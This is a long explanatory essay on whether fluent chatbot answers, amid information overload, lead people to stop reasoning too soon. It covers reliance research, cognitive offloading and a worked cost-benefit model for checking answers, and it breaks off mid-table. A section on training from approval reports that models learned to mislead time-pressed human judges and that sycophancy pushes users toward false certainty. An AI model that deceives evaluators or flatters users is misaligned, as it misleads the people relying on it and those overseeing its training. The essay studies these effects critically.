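# Fluent chatbot answers, information overload and human reasoning

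## What the question asks, and the ideas it rests on

A chatbot is a conversational program that uses a large language model to answer questions in ordinary prose. People ask chatbots for facts, advice and help with problems they would once have worked through alone, and psychologists and computer scientists have begun to measure how this affects human reasoning. The worry is that getting clear answers with almost no effort leads people to stop thinking too soon and accept errors, and that over the years they become worse at reasoning on their own.

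A woman with a full-time job and an ageing gas boiler wants to know whether a heat pump would suit her house. A web search turns up ten pages, including a manufacturer's guide, a sceptical newspaper column and a forum thread in which two owners of near-identical houses report opposite results. Reading them properly would take an evening. She asks a chatbot instead, and within seconds gets four tidy paragraphs on cost, savings, noise and insulation, ending with a recommendation. The recommendation may well be good, but she has not seen that the ten pages disagree.

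### Scarce attention

The economist Herbert Simon described her predicament in a 1971 essay. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints long extracts from it. Simon wrote that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", much as a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Most of the burden therefore falls on readers, who need an evening to read the ten free pages about heat pumps.

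Simon also proposed a test for whether a new computer or department relieves the people around it: it must take in more information than it puts out. A chatbot passes when it condenses ten pages into four paragraphs, but not when it answers a yes-or-no question with 800 words. Simon also passed on a rule he learned from his father, "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." Some people talk faster than anyone can refute them, and the rule gives the listener time to notice the flaw in the argument, which may not happen until the next day. Both remarks apply to chatbots, which spare people reading but also produce arguments faster than people can check them.

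Information overload means having more relevant information than one has the time or attention to assess. Researchers who study decisions usually draw the effect of information as an upside-down U, in which extra facts improve a decision until the person reaches the limit of what they can take in, and then make it worse. Cognitive load is a narrower idea, the demand a task places on working memory at a given moment. One dense page of tax law imposes a heavy cognitive load without causing overload, while four hundred simple emails cause overload because there are too many to get through, even though each is easy to read.

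### Quick answers and checked answers

Attention matters here because careful thinking needs it. Dual-process theory, which Güss and Powell (2026) count among the most influential theories in cognitive psychology, distinguishes fast, intuitive, effortless thinking (often called System 1) from slow, deliberate, effortful thinking (System 2). Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, gives an example of each. Recognising your maths teacher at the classroom door takes no effort, whereas finding the square root of 19,163 takes concentration and a method, and no answer comes to mind automatically.

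On some problems, the first number that comes to mind is wrong. Frederick put three of these into a short quiz, the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one of them, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and the reader must say how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, because it fits the pattern of three equal numbers. The right answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in five minutes, so 100 machines working side by side make 100 widgets in the same time. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to doubt the first answer for long enough to do it.

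Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. A third got none of the three problems right, and only 17% got all three. In a companion problem, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but nearly everyone who gets it wrong writes 10. Frederick found "10" crossed out beside "5" on answer sheets, but never the reverse, which suggests that some people who solved the problem first thought of 10. Those who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier. They guessed that 92% of people would solve it, while those who answered correctly guessed 62%.

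Critics of the theory have long objected mainly that mental processes do not sort into two types, because speed, effort, awareness and control need not go together. An experienced driver, for example, brakes quickly and without effort, yet on purpose. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, two of the theory's leading defenders, conceded in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013) that some objections hold against some versions of it, but judged the objections overstated. Wim De Neys has since argued in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* that theorists tend to assume that some answers can be reached only by deliberation, or only by intuition. Some people may intuitively see that the widgets take five minutes, in which case a correct answer does not prove that a person stopped to think.

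Research on chatbots can rely on a weaker claim than the full theory, namely that some answers come quickly, checking them takes effort, and people often skip the check. Test items of this kind suit such experiments because each has one right answer and one predictable wrong one. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven of them and set a chatbot to give sometimes the right answer and sometimes the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. Someone who consults the faulty chatbot and writes "100 minutes" might have written it anyway, so the result is hard to interpret without a comparison group who work alone, which Shaw and Nave included.

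### Fluent, coherent, clear and true

Suppose the chatbot tells the woman with the boiler that a heat pump will cost £9,000 and save her £600 a year, so it will pay for itself in 15 years. Four things about this answer are easy to confuse with one another.

She reads the answer easily. Psychologists call this feeling of ease processing fluency, and it can come from short sentences, familiar words or a good layout, whatever the content. The answer is also coherent, meaning that its parts fit together, since 9,000 divided by 600 is 15. After reading it she has a sense of clarity, a feeling of having understood. She could have that feeling without understanding, and a simple way to find out is to ask her why insulation affects the savings. The answer can be coherent and still false. If she would really save £200 a year, the purchase would take 45 years to pay off, but the answer would read the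 same, because the error is in the starting figure and the arithmetic that follows is correct.

People who explain a subject smoothly have usually spent time on it, so it is reasonable for readers to take polish as a sign of knowledge. The sign is weaker with chatbots. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that language models produce invented material in the same fluent and often confident language as fact, so users may mistake style for reliability. They add that a fluent answer can get every fact right and still have gaps in its logic. Whether polish misleads readers, and by how much, is a question for experiments.

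### When reliance goes wrong

Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act, so a person can distrust a chatbot and still use its answer when a deadline is close. Researchers therefore define the main failure, overreliance, as the act of accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Underreliance is the opposite failure, rejecting output that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act accordingly.

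One proposed cause of overreliance is automation bias, a tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. It produces errors of commission, when someone follows a wrong instruction from the system, and errors of omission, when someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

The widget problem shows how an experimenter can sort these cases, provided people commit to an answer before they see the advice.

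| Person's first answer | Chatbot's answer | Person's final answer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 | Appropriate reliance |
| 100 | 5 | 100 | Underreliance |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | Overreliance |
| 5 | 100 | 5 | Appropriate self-reliance |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | Disputed |

In the last row, the person accepted a wrong answer that they had already reached on their own. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used a traditional scheme, which counts this case as overreliance, while ten used a newer one that leaves it out because nobody can tell whether the advice made any difference. Two laboratories could therefore observe the same behaviour and report different rates of overreliance. The problem is worse in ordinary chatbot use, where there is usually no first answer to record. For example, the woman with the boiler had no view on heat pumps until she asked.

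A deeper problem with the definition, on which much of the later argument depends, is that a user can overrely less and still end up with more errors. Suppose a chatbot gets 95 questions out of 100 right. A user who accepts everything ends up with 5 errors. A warier user overrides ten answers, of which two were wrong and eight were right. Even if she corrects both wrong ones, she misses three errors and adds eight of her own, which makes 11. By the strict definition she still overrelied less than the first user. Raees and Papangelis hold that blanket acceptance of an accurate system is still not appropriate reliance, because the user is merely complying. That is a fair description of skill, but it is doubtful advice unless the user has some way to tell which five answers are wrong, and checking all hundred may be more trouble than the five errors are. A count of accepted errors is therefore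 not enough to show that people are behaving unreasonably. One also has to know how often the chatbot was right, what the user could have noticed, and how much effort scrutiny (asking for support for an answer, checking it or disputing it) would have taken.

### Three kinds of harm

Writers on this subject often slide from one complaint about chatbots to another. Three of them need separate evidence.

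The most obvious harm is an immediate wrong answer. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief containing six case citations that a language model had made up. An experimenter can study this harm in an afternoon by planting errors and counting how many go unnoticed.

Unjustified confidence is a separate problem, because it concerns what people believe about their answers. Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If someone is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers they give with 90% confidence are correct. A chatbot could raise a person's accuracy but worsen their calibration if their confidence rose more than their accuracy. The harm comes later, when the person doesn't seek a second opinion or bets too much on the answer. Experimenters can detect poor calibration only if they collect confidence ratings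 as well as scores, as Shaw and Nave did.

Another harm is lower unaided performance later, where unaided performance means how well people do the task without the chatbot. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. The term doesn't cover a student who never learned to structure an essay, though her unaided performance may be just as poor. Only a test without the chatbot can reveal lower unaided performance. Ideally, the test includes a comparison group who never had the chatbot and takes place after enough time for practice to matter.

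These harms can occur separately. A chatbot that never made a mistake could still leave its users unable to manage without it. How much that would matter depends on the ability lost. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that losing mental arithmetic to calculators matters little for most people, because calculators are highly reliable and the skill is narrow. They worry that chatbots affect judgement, writing and critical reasoning all at once, that chatbots are less reliable in these areas than calculators are at arithmetic, and that people need these same abilities to notice when a chatbot is wrong. This argument is about what could happen. They acknowledge that the known instances of harm so far are often isolated cases, which they attribute partly to the lack of good ways to measure such harm.

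### Four links in the claim

The full claim, that fluent answers in an overloaded world make people reason worse, is a chain of smaller ones:

1. People believe a fluent, well-explained answer more readily than a clumsy one with the same content.
2. Information overload strengthens this effect, because people with too much to read lean harder on how easy an answer is to take in.
3. People accept wrong answers more often than reasonable trust in a usually reliable source would explain.
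4. Repeated reliance lowers unaided performance.

Each link could be false even if the others are true. If fluency added little, people might still accept errors because chatbots are so often right. If overload made no difference, someone with a free afternoon would be at as much risk as someone with ten minutes. Loss of ability hardly depends on fluency, since lack of practice alone could cause it. Evidence for one link is therefore not evidence for another, and a laboratory result about planted errors in a half-hour session has no direct bearing on the effects of ten years of use.

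Writers on the subject take one of three positions, or a mixture of them. The first is that clear answers end thinking too soon. Shaw and Nave call the result cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. The second is that relying on chatbots is a sensible use of limited attention and an extension of cognitive offloading. People have always offloaded in this way when they hand a defined part of a mental task to a tool and keep control of the reasoning. The third is that the outcome depends on how companies design chatbots and how people use them. Shaw and Nave do not hold the first position without qualification, because they also write that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best thing to do, and they describe people's vulnerability to its errors as "a design and education challenge".

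## The case that clear answers end thinking too soon

The worry that clear answers cut thinking short predates today's chatbots. In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argued that people use the feeling of understanding something as a cue to stop looking into it, and that others can produce this feeling on purpose. His examples were conspiracy theories and bureaucratic metrics. Psychologists and computer scientists have since made related arguments about AI, though they disagree about what goes wrong.

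### A signal for when to stop

The argument starts from the fact that people don't have time to investigate everything that matters to them. In a 2022 lecture, *Hostile Epistemology*, Nguyen lists some things he had failed to investigate that week: a new brand of vitamins for his children, the background of a doctor at a walk-in clinic, and whether an updated spreadsheet still calculated his students' grades correctly. There is almost always more to check on a practical question, so people need a rough way to decide when they have thought about it enough and can move on.

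Nguyen proposes that people treat confusion as a reason to keep thinking about a question and a sense of clarity as a reason to stop. They can still return to the question later, but they give it lower priority than whatever still puzzles them, and a busy person may never get back to it.

Such a signal has to be imperfect. To be certain that she understood heat pumps, the woman with the boiler would have to do the investigation that the signal is supposed to spare her. The feeling must therefore come sooner and with less effort than full understanding, so she can have the feeling without the understanding. If someone gives her the feeling before she finds the flaws in what they are telling her, she will stop looking and miss them. Nguyen compares this to a Potemkin village, where facades are enough as long as nobody tries the doors. Someone willing to mislead her also has an advantage over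 an honest explainer, who has to keep the explanation true as well as clear.

Nguyen argues that ease is only the simplest part of clarity, in reply to the doubt that anyone would drop an important inquiry because a text was easy to read. People who understand a subject can see how its parts connect, explain new cases and pass the explanation on. A set of ideas that makes people feel they are doing these things will feel like understanding, whether or not it is true. Someone who believes that a hidden group controls the press can explain any critical news report at once, and may even have predicted it. Metrics have a similar appeal, though usually no one means harm. At a university where Nguyen once worked, his students' test scores fed automatically into targets for the department and then for the whole institution, so he could quickly show how a multiple-choice test served the university's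 "core values". He worries that such neatness discourages people from asking whether the numbers measure a good education.

Nguyen is kinder to believers than other philosophers have been, because he sees them as using a reasonable shortcut in a setting where it fails. Quassim Cassam, by contrast, attributes a man's belief that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job to his gullibility and cynicism.

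He calls the idea that clarity signals people to stop thinking his "ruling supposition", and admits that his argument shows only that it is a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. He argues that it would explain several things, including the appeal of conspiracy theories and the persistence of league tables. But these have other possible explanations, some of which he mentions. People may accept an oversimplified story because it comforts them or marks them as members of a group. His case studies cannot separate these causes. An experiment to separate them would need to keep the content of an explanation fixed, vary how clear it feels, and record how soon people stop looking for more.

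### From conspiracy theories to AI

Nguyen's paper came out before ChatGPT, and the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett brought it into the debate about AI. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) cites it for the point that simple or numerical explanations can make people feel they understand when they don't. Their subject is AI in science, which includes many tools that aren't chatbots. But one use they describe, which they call the Oracle, is close to the heat pump case. Scientists hope for a tool that will read and summarise a literature too large for any of them to get through.

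Messeri and Crockett warn of an illusion of understanding, in which people believe they understand more than they do. This can happen even when an answer is correct, because the mistake is about one's own understanding. In one experiment they cite, people rated their understanding of a phenomenon more highly after learning that scientists understood it, although they had been given no explanation. Other studies found that people overestimate what they know after searching the internet for explanations, and that students do so after answering test questions with help from AI. Messeri and Crockett acknowledge that these illusions are not unique to AI. The experiments show that people mistake access to knowledge for knowledge, which supports part of Nguyen's argument, but they do not show that this mistake made anyone stop inquiring.

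A second illusion is that nothing has been left out. Scientists who rely on AI tools may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those the tools can test. The woman with the boiler could similarly mistake four paragraphs on cost, savings, noise and insulation for a complete list. If the size of her radiators also matters, nothing in the answer prompts her to ask about it. A clear answer could hide an omission like this even when every sentence in it is true, so checking each sentence would not reveal it.

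*Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a review of research on judgement and AI, applies similar reasoning to chatbots, arguing that users often stop searching once a fluent and coherent answer appears. The review puts more weight on motive than Nguyen does. It argues that people come to the chatbot hoping to confirm something, word the question accordingly, and then take the reply as independent support. In that case, the search may end more because the answer was welcome than because it was clear. The review's opening example is a manager who has a chatbot translate his emails from Hebrew into Thai and sends them without any reliable way to check them. Although this shows unchecked reliance, it is a poor example of the effect of fluency, because someone who cannot judge the Thai cannot be persuaded by how well it reads.

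### Tri-System Theory

Shaw and Nave start from psychology. Dual-process theories, they argue, assume that all thinking happens inside the head, and this no longer describes people who consult AI as they reason. Their Tri-System Theory therefore adds a System 3, artificial cognition, to the fast System 1 and the slow System 2. They define it as external to the brain, automated, driven by data and responsive to the user. Systems 1 and 2 can call on it, and it can also take their place. The theory lists several routes from a question to an answer, which would look like this for the widget problem:

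| Route | What the person does | On the widget problem |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | Gives the first answer that comes to mind | Writes 100 |
| Deliberation | Notices a doubt and thinks it through | Doubts 100 and works out 5 |
| Cognitive offloading | Gets help with part of the task and keeps reasoning | Asks how long one machine takes per widget, then works out the rest |
| Cognitive surrender | Thinks briefly, then adopts the chatbot's answer unchecked | Skims the problem, asks the chatbot and writes what it gives |
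| Autopilot | Passes on the answer without thinking about the question | Pastes in the problem unread and copies the reply |
| Hybrid routes | Checks, overrides or later justifies the chatbot's answer | Gets 100, tries it with one machine and rejects it |

Offloading and surrender can look the same from outside, since in both cases a person asks a chatbot and writes down a number. The difference is supposed to be who directs the reasoning, though someone who surrenders may believe she reached the answer herself. Shaw and Nave also distinguish surrender from automation bias, which they treat as a matter of particular errors. They describe surrender as a broader disposition to depend on AI, in which the person stops deliberating altogether.

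Their explanation is close to Nguyen's. Noticing a conflict or feeling unsure normally triggers slow thinking, and they propose that fluent, confident answers weaken those feelings. But their experiments did not test this part of the theory, because they varied the chatbot's accuracy and not its fluency. The results therefore cannot show whether people would have followed a clumsily worded answer just as often.

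It is also unclear whether surrender is a new process or a new name for deference, since people have long taken answers from doctors and encyclopaedias without checking them. Shaw and Nave define surrender by what happens in a person's mind, but they had to infer it from behaviour. When the chatbot was wrong, they counted following it as surrender, and overriding it to give the right answer as offloading. Someone who thought hard about the faulty explanation and found it convincing would therefore count as having surrendered, and someone who ignored the chatbot's reply and solved the problem alone would count as having offloaded, despite delegating none of the thinking. When the chatbot was right, the responses did not show whether a person had checked its answer or copied it blindly.

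Shaw and Nave tried to distinguish surrender from ordinary deference by rewarding correct answers and telling people after each item whether they had been right. If people defer because they think the chatbot is accurate, they argued, then learning of its errors should make them defer less. People did follow wrong answers less, but many still followed them. That result fits both surrender and ordinary deference by people who gradually lower their opinion of a source. A more direct test would present the same wrong answers as the work of a human expert. If people accepted them as often and felt as sure, a third system would hardly be needed to explain the result. Chatbots might still matter a great deal, because they make an apparent expert available for every question at any hour.

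### Epistemia

The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi and his co-authors attribute the problem largely to the machine. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025), they use the word "epistemia" for a condition in which a text's plausibility replaces any assessment of whether it is true. A search engine returns documents for the reader to judge, but a chatbot searches, selects and explains in a single reply, so the reader can skip the judging and get what they call "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment".

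They argue that this differs from automation bias because people can only trust a system too much if it could in principle deserve trust. A language model, they say, does not qualify, because it cannot form or revise beliefs and only picks likely continuations of a text. They conclude that epistemia persists even when the answers are accurate, because the harm is that no evaluation took place. In the Scientific American article *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi compares this to discovering that your doctor has never encountered a body and has only read millions of patient reports. The explanations might sound just as persuasive as before, but you would hear them differently.

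The distinction from automation bias is weak. Autopilots have no beliefs either, yet pilots can trust them more or less than their reliability warrants. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that attaching search and other tools to a language model makes it "more convincing rather than more knowing". That seems wrong for some tasks, because a chatbot that runs a calculation and corrects its figure has tested a claim against something other than the likely next word. The case for early stopping doesn't depend on this description of the machine, since a reader can also stop too soon over a textbook whose author understood the subject perfectly.

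Their claim that the harm survives accuracy is harder to dismiss and also harder to test. A test would have to show that readers who skip the evaluation lose something that counting errors will not detect, such as the ability to explain the answer or to notice when a later one is wrong. It is also unsettled whether the fault lies in the chatbots' design or in the people who use them. The paper calls epistemia an architectural phenomenon, not a psychological quirk, while the Scientific American article calls it "a flaw in people's interpretation of these models". Teaching people about chatbots might cure a flaw in their interpretation, but it can do less about one that comes from the design. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), for which evaluators judged answers from several models over three rounds, attributes the failure to plausible output and readers' shortcuts together.

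*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) accepts that the danger is real but describes it differently. It argues that language models leave out the reasoning a person would have done and also reproduce its outward form, including definitions, counterarguments and qualifications. This bears on Nguyen's argument because careful readers look for these features when deciding whether someone has thought a question through. A paragraph of objections used to be fair evidence that the writer had spent time considering them. If a chatbot can supply that paragraph in seconds whether or not it has the subject right, even a reader who checks for signs of careful thought may stop thinking too early.

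### Training on approval

Unlike Nguyen's manipulators, the companies that build chatbots mostly do not set out to deceive, but their training methods could still lead chatbots to give convincing wrong answers. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then commonly adjust it using people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. But a rater can only reward what seems right to her. If she has only a few minutes to judge an answer to a hard question, the model's score can rise either because it is right more often or because its mistakes are harder to spot, and her ratings will not show which.

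In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages and its solutions to programming problems. After training on human approval, the models were better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which judges passed wrong answers as correct rose by 24.1% for the passages and 18.3% for the programs. The researchers called this effect unintended sophistry, since nobody had asked the models to deceive. The models were small even then, so the figures are weak evidence about the chatbots of 2026. The results do show that training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing, at least when the people judging are short of time.

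Later work has concentrated on a related fault, sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* attributes it to the same training, because raters tend to prefer answers that are agreeable as well as fluent and confident. The review also reports recent mathematical models in which even mild sycophancy leads an ideally rational user into false certainty. The user states a view, the chatbot leans towards it, the user grows more confident, and the cycle repeats. In these models, warning the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic does not remove the effect. Because the models assume idealised reasoners, they show that such a spiral is possible, but not how many people fall into one. They also concern agreement, which can mislead even when an answer is clumsy and unclear.

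Developers can reward correctness itself, and not only approval, when a computer can check the result, as with a sum or a program that must pass certain tests. The pressure to seem right should therefore be strongest where no such check exists. Nguyen similarly argues that builders with a bad theory of bridges find out when the bridges fall down, whereas someone with a bad theory of morality or politics may never get such a clear sign. If both points hold, a chatbot is most likely to be convincing and wrong when it gives advice about how to live or whom to vote for, and its user is least likely to find out.

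### Whether exploitation needs an exploiter

Saying that chatbots exploit a weakness in human thinking, in Nguyen's broad sense of "exploit", doesn't accuse anyone of intending it. Nguyen calls an environment hostile if its features work against people's vulnerabilities, whether or not anyone meant them to. A superb pastry shop, for example, is hostile to his efforts to eat well. *Hostile Epistemology* adds the example of junk food makers, who may simply try different recipes and keep whatever sells. They can end up with food that exploits a craving for sugar and salt without planning to.

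Nguyen borrows a test from the philosopher A. W. Eaton. An effect is part of a thing's function if people keep reproducing the thing because of that effect, even if its designer did not intend it. So if a metric spreads from one bureaucracy to another because it is seductive, being seductive is part of its function. Training on approval can meet this test. When raters prefer an answer because it feels complete, and training makes such answers more common, the feeling of completeness is one reason later answers take that form. Fluency that a model picks up merely from predicting well-written text does not meet the test. It would be closer to Nguyen's example of Mars, which is hostile to humans although hostility is not its function. The difference matters mainly for remedies, because a company can change what it rewards more easily than it can stop a language model from writing well.

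The test is also too broad. A good textbook stays in print partly because students find it clear, but it doesn't exploit them. It differs from the conspiracy theory because its clear explanations are usually true. Nguyen himself cites an analysis by the psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who found that ease of processing is a useful guide to truth when people meet more true statements than false ones, and a better guide as the proportion of true ones rises. By the same reasoning, the more often a chatbot's clear answers are right, the more sensible it is to stop at one, even if the remaining errors are harder to notice.

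## The case that relying on chatbots is a sensible use of limited attention

The woman with the boiler has a full-time job and was never going to spend an evening comparing ten web pages. Without a chatbot, she would probably have skimmed the first two results or rung a heating firm that profits from selling heat pumps. People who defend relying on chatbots compare it with what users would otherwise have done. Psychologists call an analysis resource-rational if it judges a decision by how well it uses the time and mental capacity the person has. Ibrahim and colleagues draw on this work to explain why people accept a model's output without verifying it when a task demands more than they can process. They present this as a cause of overreliance, but the same explanation can serve as a defence, because accepting the answer may be the best option for someone with no evening to spare.

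### Tools that do some of the thinking

Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define offloading as using physical action to change a task so that it demands less of the mind. Their examples are tilting your head to make sense of a rotated image and programming a phone to remind you of an appointment. This definition doesn't require people to keep control of the reasoning, so it is broader than the offloading that Shaw and Nave contrast with surrender. On this view, asking a chatbot is another example of the offloading people do all day.

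Offloading usually works. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, Ngai and Gilbert (2026) call strategies such as setting reminders highly effective, but add that people are biased in choosing when to use them. Experimenters measure this bias by awarding fewer points for items remembered with help. Suppose a volunteer earns ten points for each item she remembers unaided, but only six if she uses reminders, which never fail. If she would remember 70% of the items on her own, she would average seven points per item without reminders, so she should decline them.

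People typically take reminders more often than they should by this standard, according to *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, a review of such experiments. One reason is that they underrate their own memory, and someone who thinks her memory is poor is right to want help. But a group whom the experimenters had made overconfident still took too many reminders, so misjudgement cannot be the only reason. The review also links the excess to a wish to avoid effort. A defender of offloading can reply that avoiding effort is itself a benefit. A volunteer who gives up a point to avoid a tedious memory task has not obviously made a mistake, even though the scoring counts it as one.

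Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, expect people to lose skills they offload entirely, but doubt that the damage would spread to basic abilities such as working memory and selective attention. Research on cognitive training has generally found that people who practise one mental task improve at that task and not much else. If practice does so little for basic abilities, losing it may not harm them much either. That inference is plausible but untested over long periods, and Cash and colleagues point out that schooling does seem to change these abilities modestly.

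The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the bolder claim in 1998 that a tool can be part of a person's mind. In their best-known example, which *Enacting Media* retells, a man called Otto has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to store what other people keep in memory. If the notebook is reliable, trustworthy and always to hand, its contents can count among Otto's beliefs. Otto acts on an entry without verifying it, just as other people act on their memory of a friend's address. If a chatbot could play the same role, asking it something and believing the reply would be much like remembering, and it would be odd to complain that the user had stopped thinking too soon. In an interview that Downes (2025) quotes, Clark predicts that people will routinely extend their minds with "more personalized A.I."

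The comparison with Otto fails because he presumably wrote the entries himself, when he had some reason to believe them, whereas the woman with the boiler is seeing the chatbot's figures for the first time. The theory also gives no independent reason to trust a chatbot, since a tool must already be trustworthy to count as part of someone's mind. Even a record that people made themselves can mislead them. In a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo, described in New Scientist, volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it. When the researchers slipped in an extra word, the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along. According to the same article, Clark regards offloading as neither good nor bad in itself, and worries about what would happen if a power cut or cyberattack took these services away.

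*Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* explains that distributed cognition studies how people and tools share mental work. This approach avoids the argument about where the mind ends. It suggests that a woman using a chatbot to choose a heating system may choose better than she could alone, provided that she or the chatbot catches the important errors.

### Vigilance and ease

There is some reason to think she would catch a few. The cognitive scientists Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues argued in 2010 that people are less gullible than they seem. Listening to others is worthwhile only for someone with some protection against being misled, and the researchers proposed that people have a set of mental mechanisms for this, called epistemic vigilance. People weigh how competent and well-meaning a speaker seems, and notice when a claim clashes with what they already believe.

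Research on how people judge truth broadly fits this picture. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* reports in its survey of earlier work that people rate a statement as truer when it comes from an expert, and favour statements that agree with their beliefs. The second finding is weaker evidence for vigilance, because people who simply believe what suits them would do the same.

Vigilance would let the woman trust a chatbot that has usually been right and still reject an answer that assumed she lived in a flat. It helps her less with the savings figure, because she had no view on heat pumps before she asked, so a wrong figure wouldn't contradict anything she believes. She also can't watch the chatbot for the pauses and awkwardness that might show that a salesman didn't know his subject.

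Ease of reading may also be a better guide than its critics think. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, asked when it is reasonable to treat ease as a sign of truth. They focused mainly on statements that feel easy because people have met them before. There is one true figure for the height of the Great Pyramid and countless false ones, so people should hear the true figure more often than any particular false one. Most speakers also say what they believe. In addition, true statements fit together, and people take in coherent material more easily.

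Reber and Unkelbach give an example with 100 familiar statements, of which 90 are true. They assume that a person believes about 60% of both the true and the false statements, roughly the share of familiar statements believed in an earlier experiment. She then accepts 54 of the true statements and rejects four of the false ones, so she judges 58 of the 100 correctly. Reber and Unkelbach consider her reliance on ease justified because this is better than chance. If only ten of the statements were true, she would judge 42 correctly, which is worse than chance.

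Reber and Unkelbach's example of 100 statements, 90 of them true, supports trusting a good source more than it supports trusting ease of processing. Someone who believed every statement would be right 90 times. Because Reber and Unkelbach assume that repetition makes false statements as easy to process as true ones, nobody could use ease to pick out the ten false ones. They think this assumption, if anything, understates how well fluency indicates truth, because false statements may fit less well with what people know. The assumption could be nearly accurate for a chatbot, since the same model writes right and wrong answers in the same style.

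People can learn to distrust statements that are easy to process. In an experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, volunteers first saw clearly printed statements that were all false and faint ones that were all true. Afterwards they were more inclined to believe statements that were hard to process. But the volunteers knew which training statements were true, and chatbot users seldom have that advantage.

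### When a check is worth making

Suppose a chatbot tells the woman which documents to take to an appointment at the council offices. She could look at the council's website to make sure. Whether she should depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the answer is wrong
- *d*, the chance that a check would catch the error
- *L*, the loss from acting on a wrong answer
- *c*, the cost of checking

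If she doesn't check, she loses *p* × *L* on average. If she does, she pays *c* and still suffers from the errors she fails to catch, which cost her *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is therefore the better choice when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the chatbot has a 10% chance of being wrong, the website would reveal the mistake eight times out of ten, and a wasted trip would take 100 minutes. A check then saves her 0.10 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 minutes on average, so it is worth making if it takes five minutes but not if it takes ten. When she is overloaded, giving up five minutes may be as bad for her as giving up ten on a quiet day, because something more urgent has to wait. She would then be right to skip the check, even though she knows one answer in ten is wrong.

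This simple calculation overstates the benefit of checking because it assumes that a check never makes things worse. Suppose that when the chatbot is right, she misreads the website 5% of the time and wastes a trip. That loses her 0.90 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 minutes on average and cuts the saving from 8 minutes to 3.5, so even the five-minute check takes longer than it saves. But the calculation also leaves out practice. If checking answers keeps up an ability that she will need later, a check that loses her two minutes today may still be worthwhile.

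If bad advice about the heat pump would cost her £3,000 and the other figures stay the same, a check is worth £240, and most people would give up an evening for that. The whole recommendation depends on the £600 annual saving, so a second opinion on that one figure could catch the most expensive mistake in a few minutes. The case for skipping checks is strongest for the many small questions people ask, and it doesn't justify skipping them for a large purchase.

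The value of *d* depends on how a person checks an answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a chatbot's replies to 77 people. Some of those who relied heavily on the chatbot hesitated over an error and asked it follow-up questions, but accepted the error in the end. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure takes little effort, but it doesn't catch a mistake that the chatbot repeats.

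Liu and colleagues also observe that one cannot tell from people's final answers whether they engaged in "active rational reliance" or "passive blind compliance". In their own study, for example, they set the time limits so that participants would need the chatbot's help to finish, which meant that every check used up scarce time. A participant who copied a wrong answer may have been careless, or she may have judged correctly that she had no time to look it up.

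### Answers that all look alike

The calculation works only for someone who knows *p*, and users don't. Suppose the woman assumes that the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time when the true figure is 15%. She skips a 5-minute check because she expects it to save her only 4 minutes, when it would actually save her 12 on average. Since her reasoning is sound and only her estimate is wrong, telling her how often the chatbot makes mistakes would help her more than telling her to think harder about each answer.

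Even an accurate estimate may not be enough, because an average hides the difference between easy and hard questions. Imagine that she asks 100 questions, each with the same stakes as the council appointment. Eighty are routine, and the chatbot gets 2% of them wrong. The other twenty are hard, and it gets 42% of those wrong. That makes ten errors in all, exactly the 10% she expects. Her average saving in minutes over the 100 questions, after paying for the checks, depends on which answers she checks:

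| What she checks | Each check costs 5 minutes | Each check costs 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 answers | 300 | −200 |
| Only the 20 hard ones | 572 | 472 |

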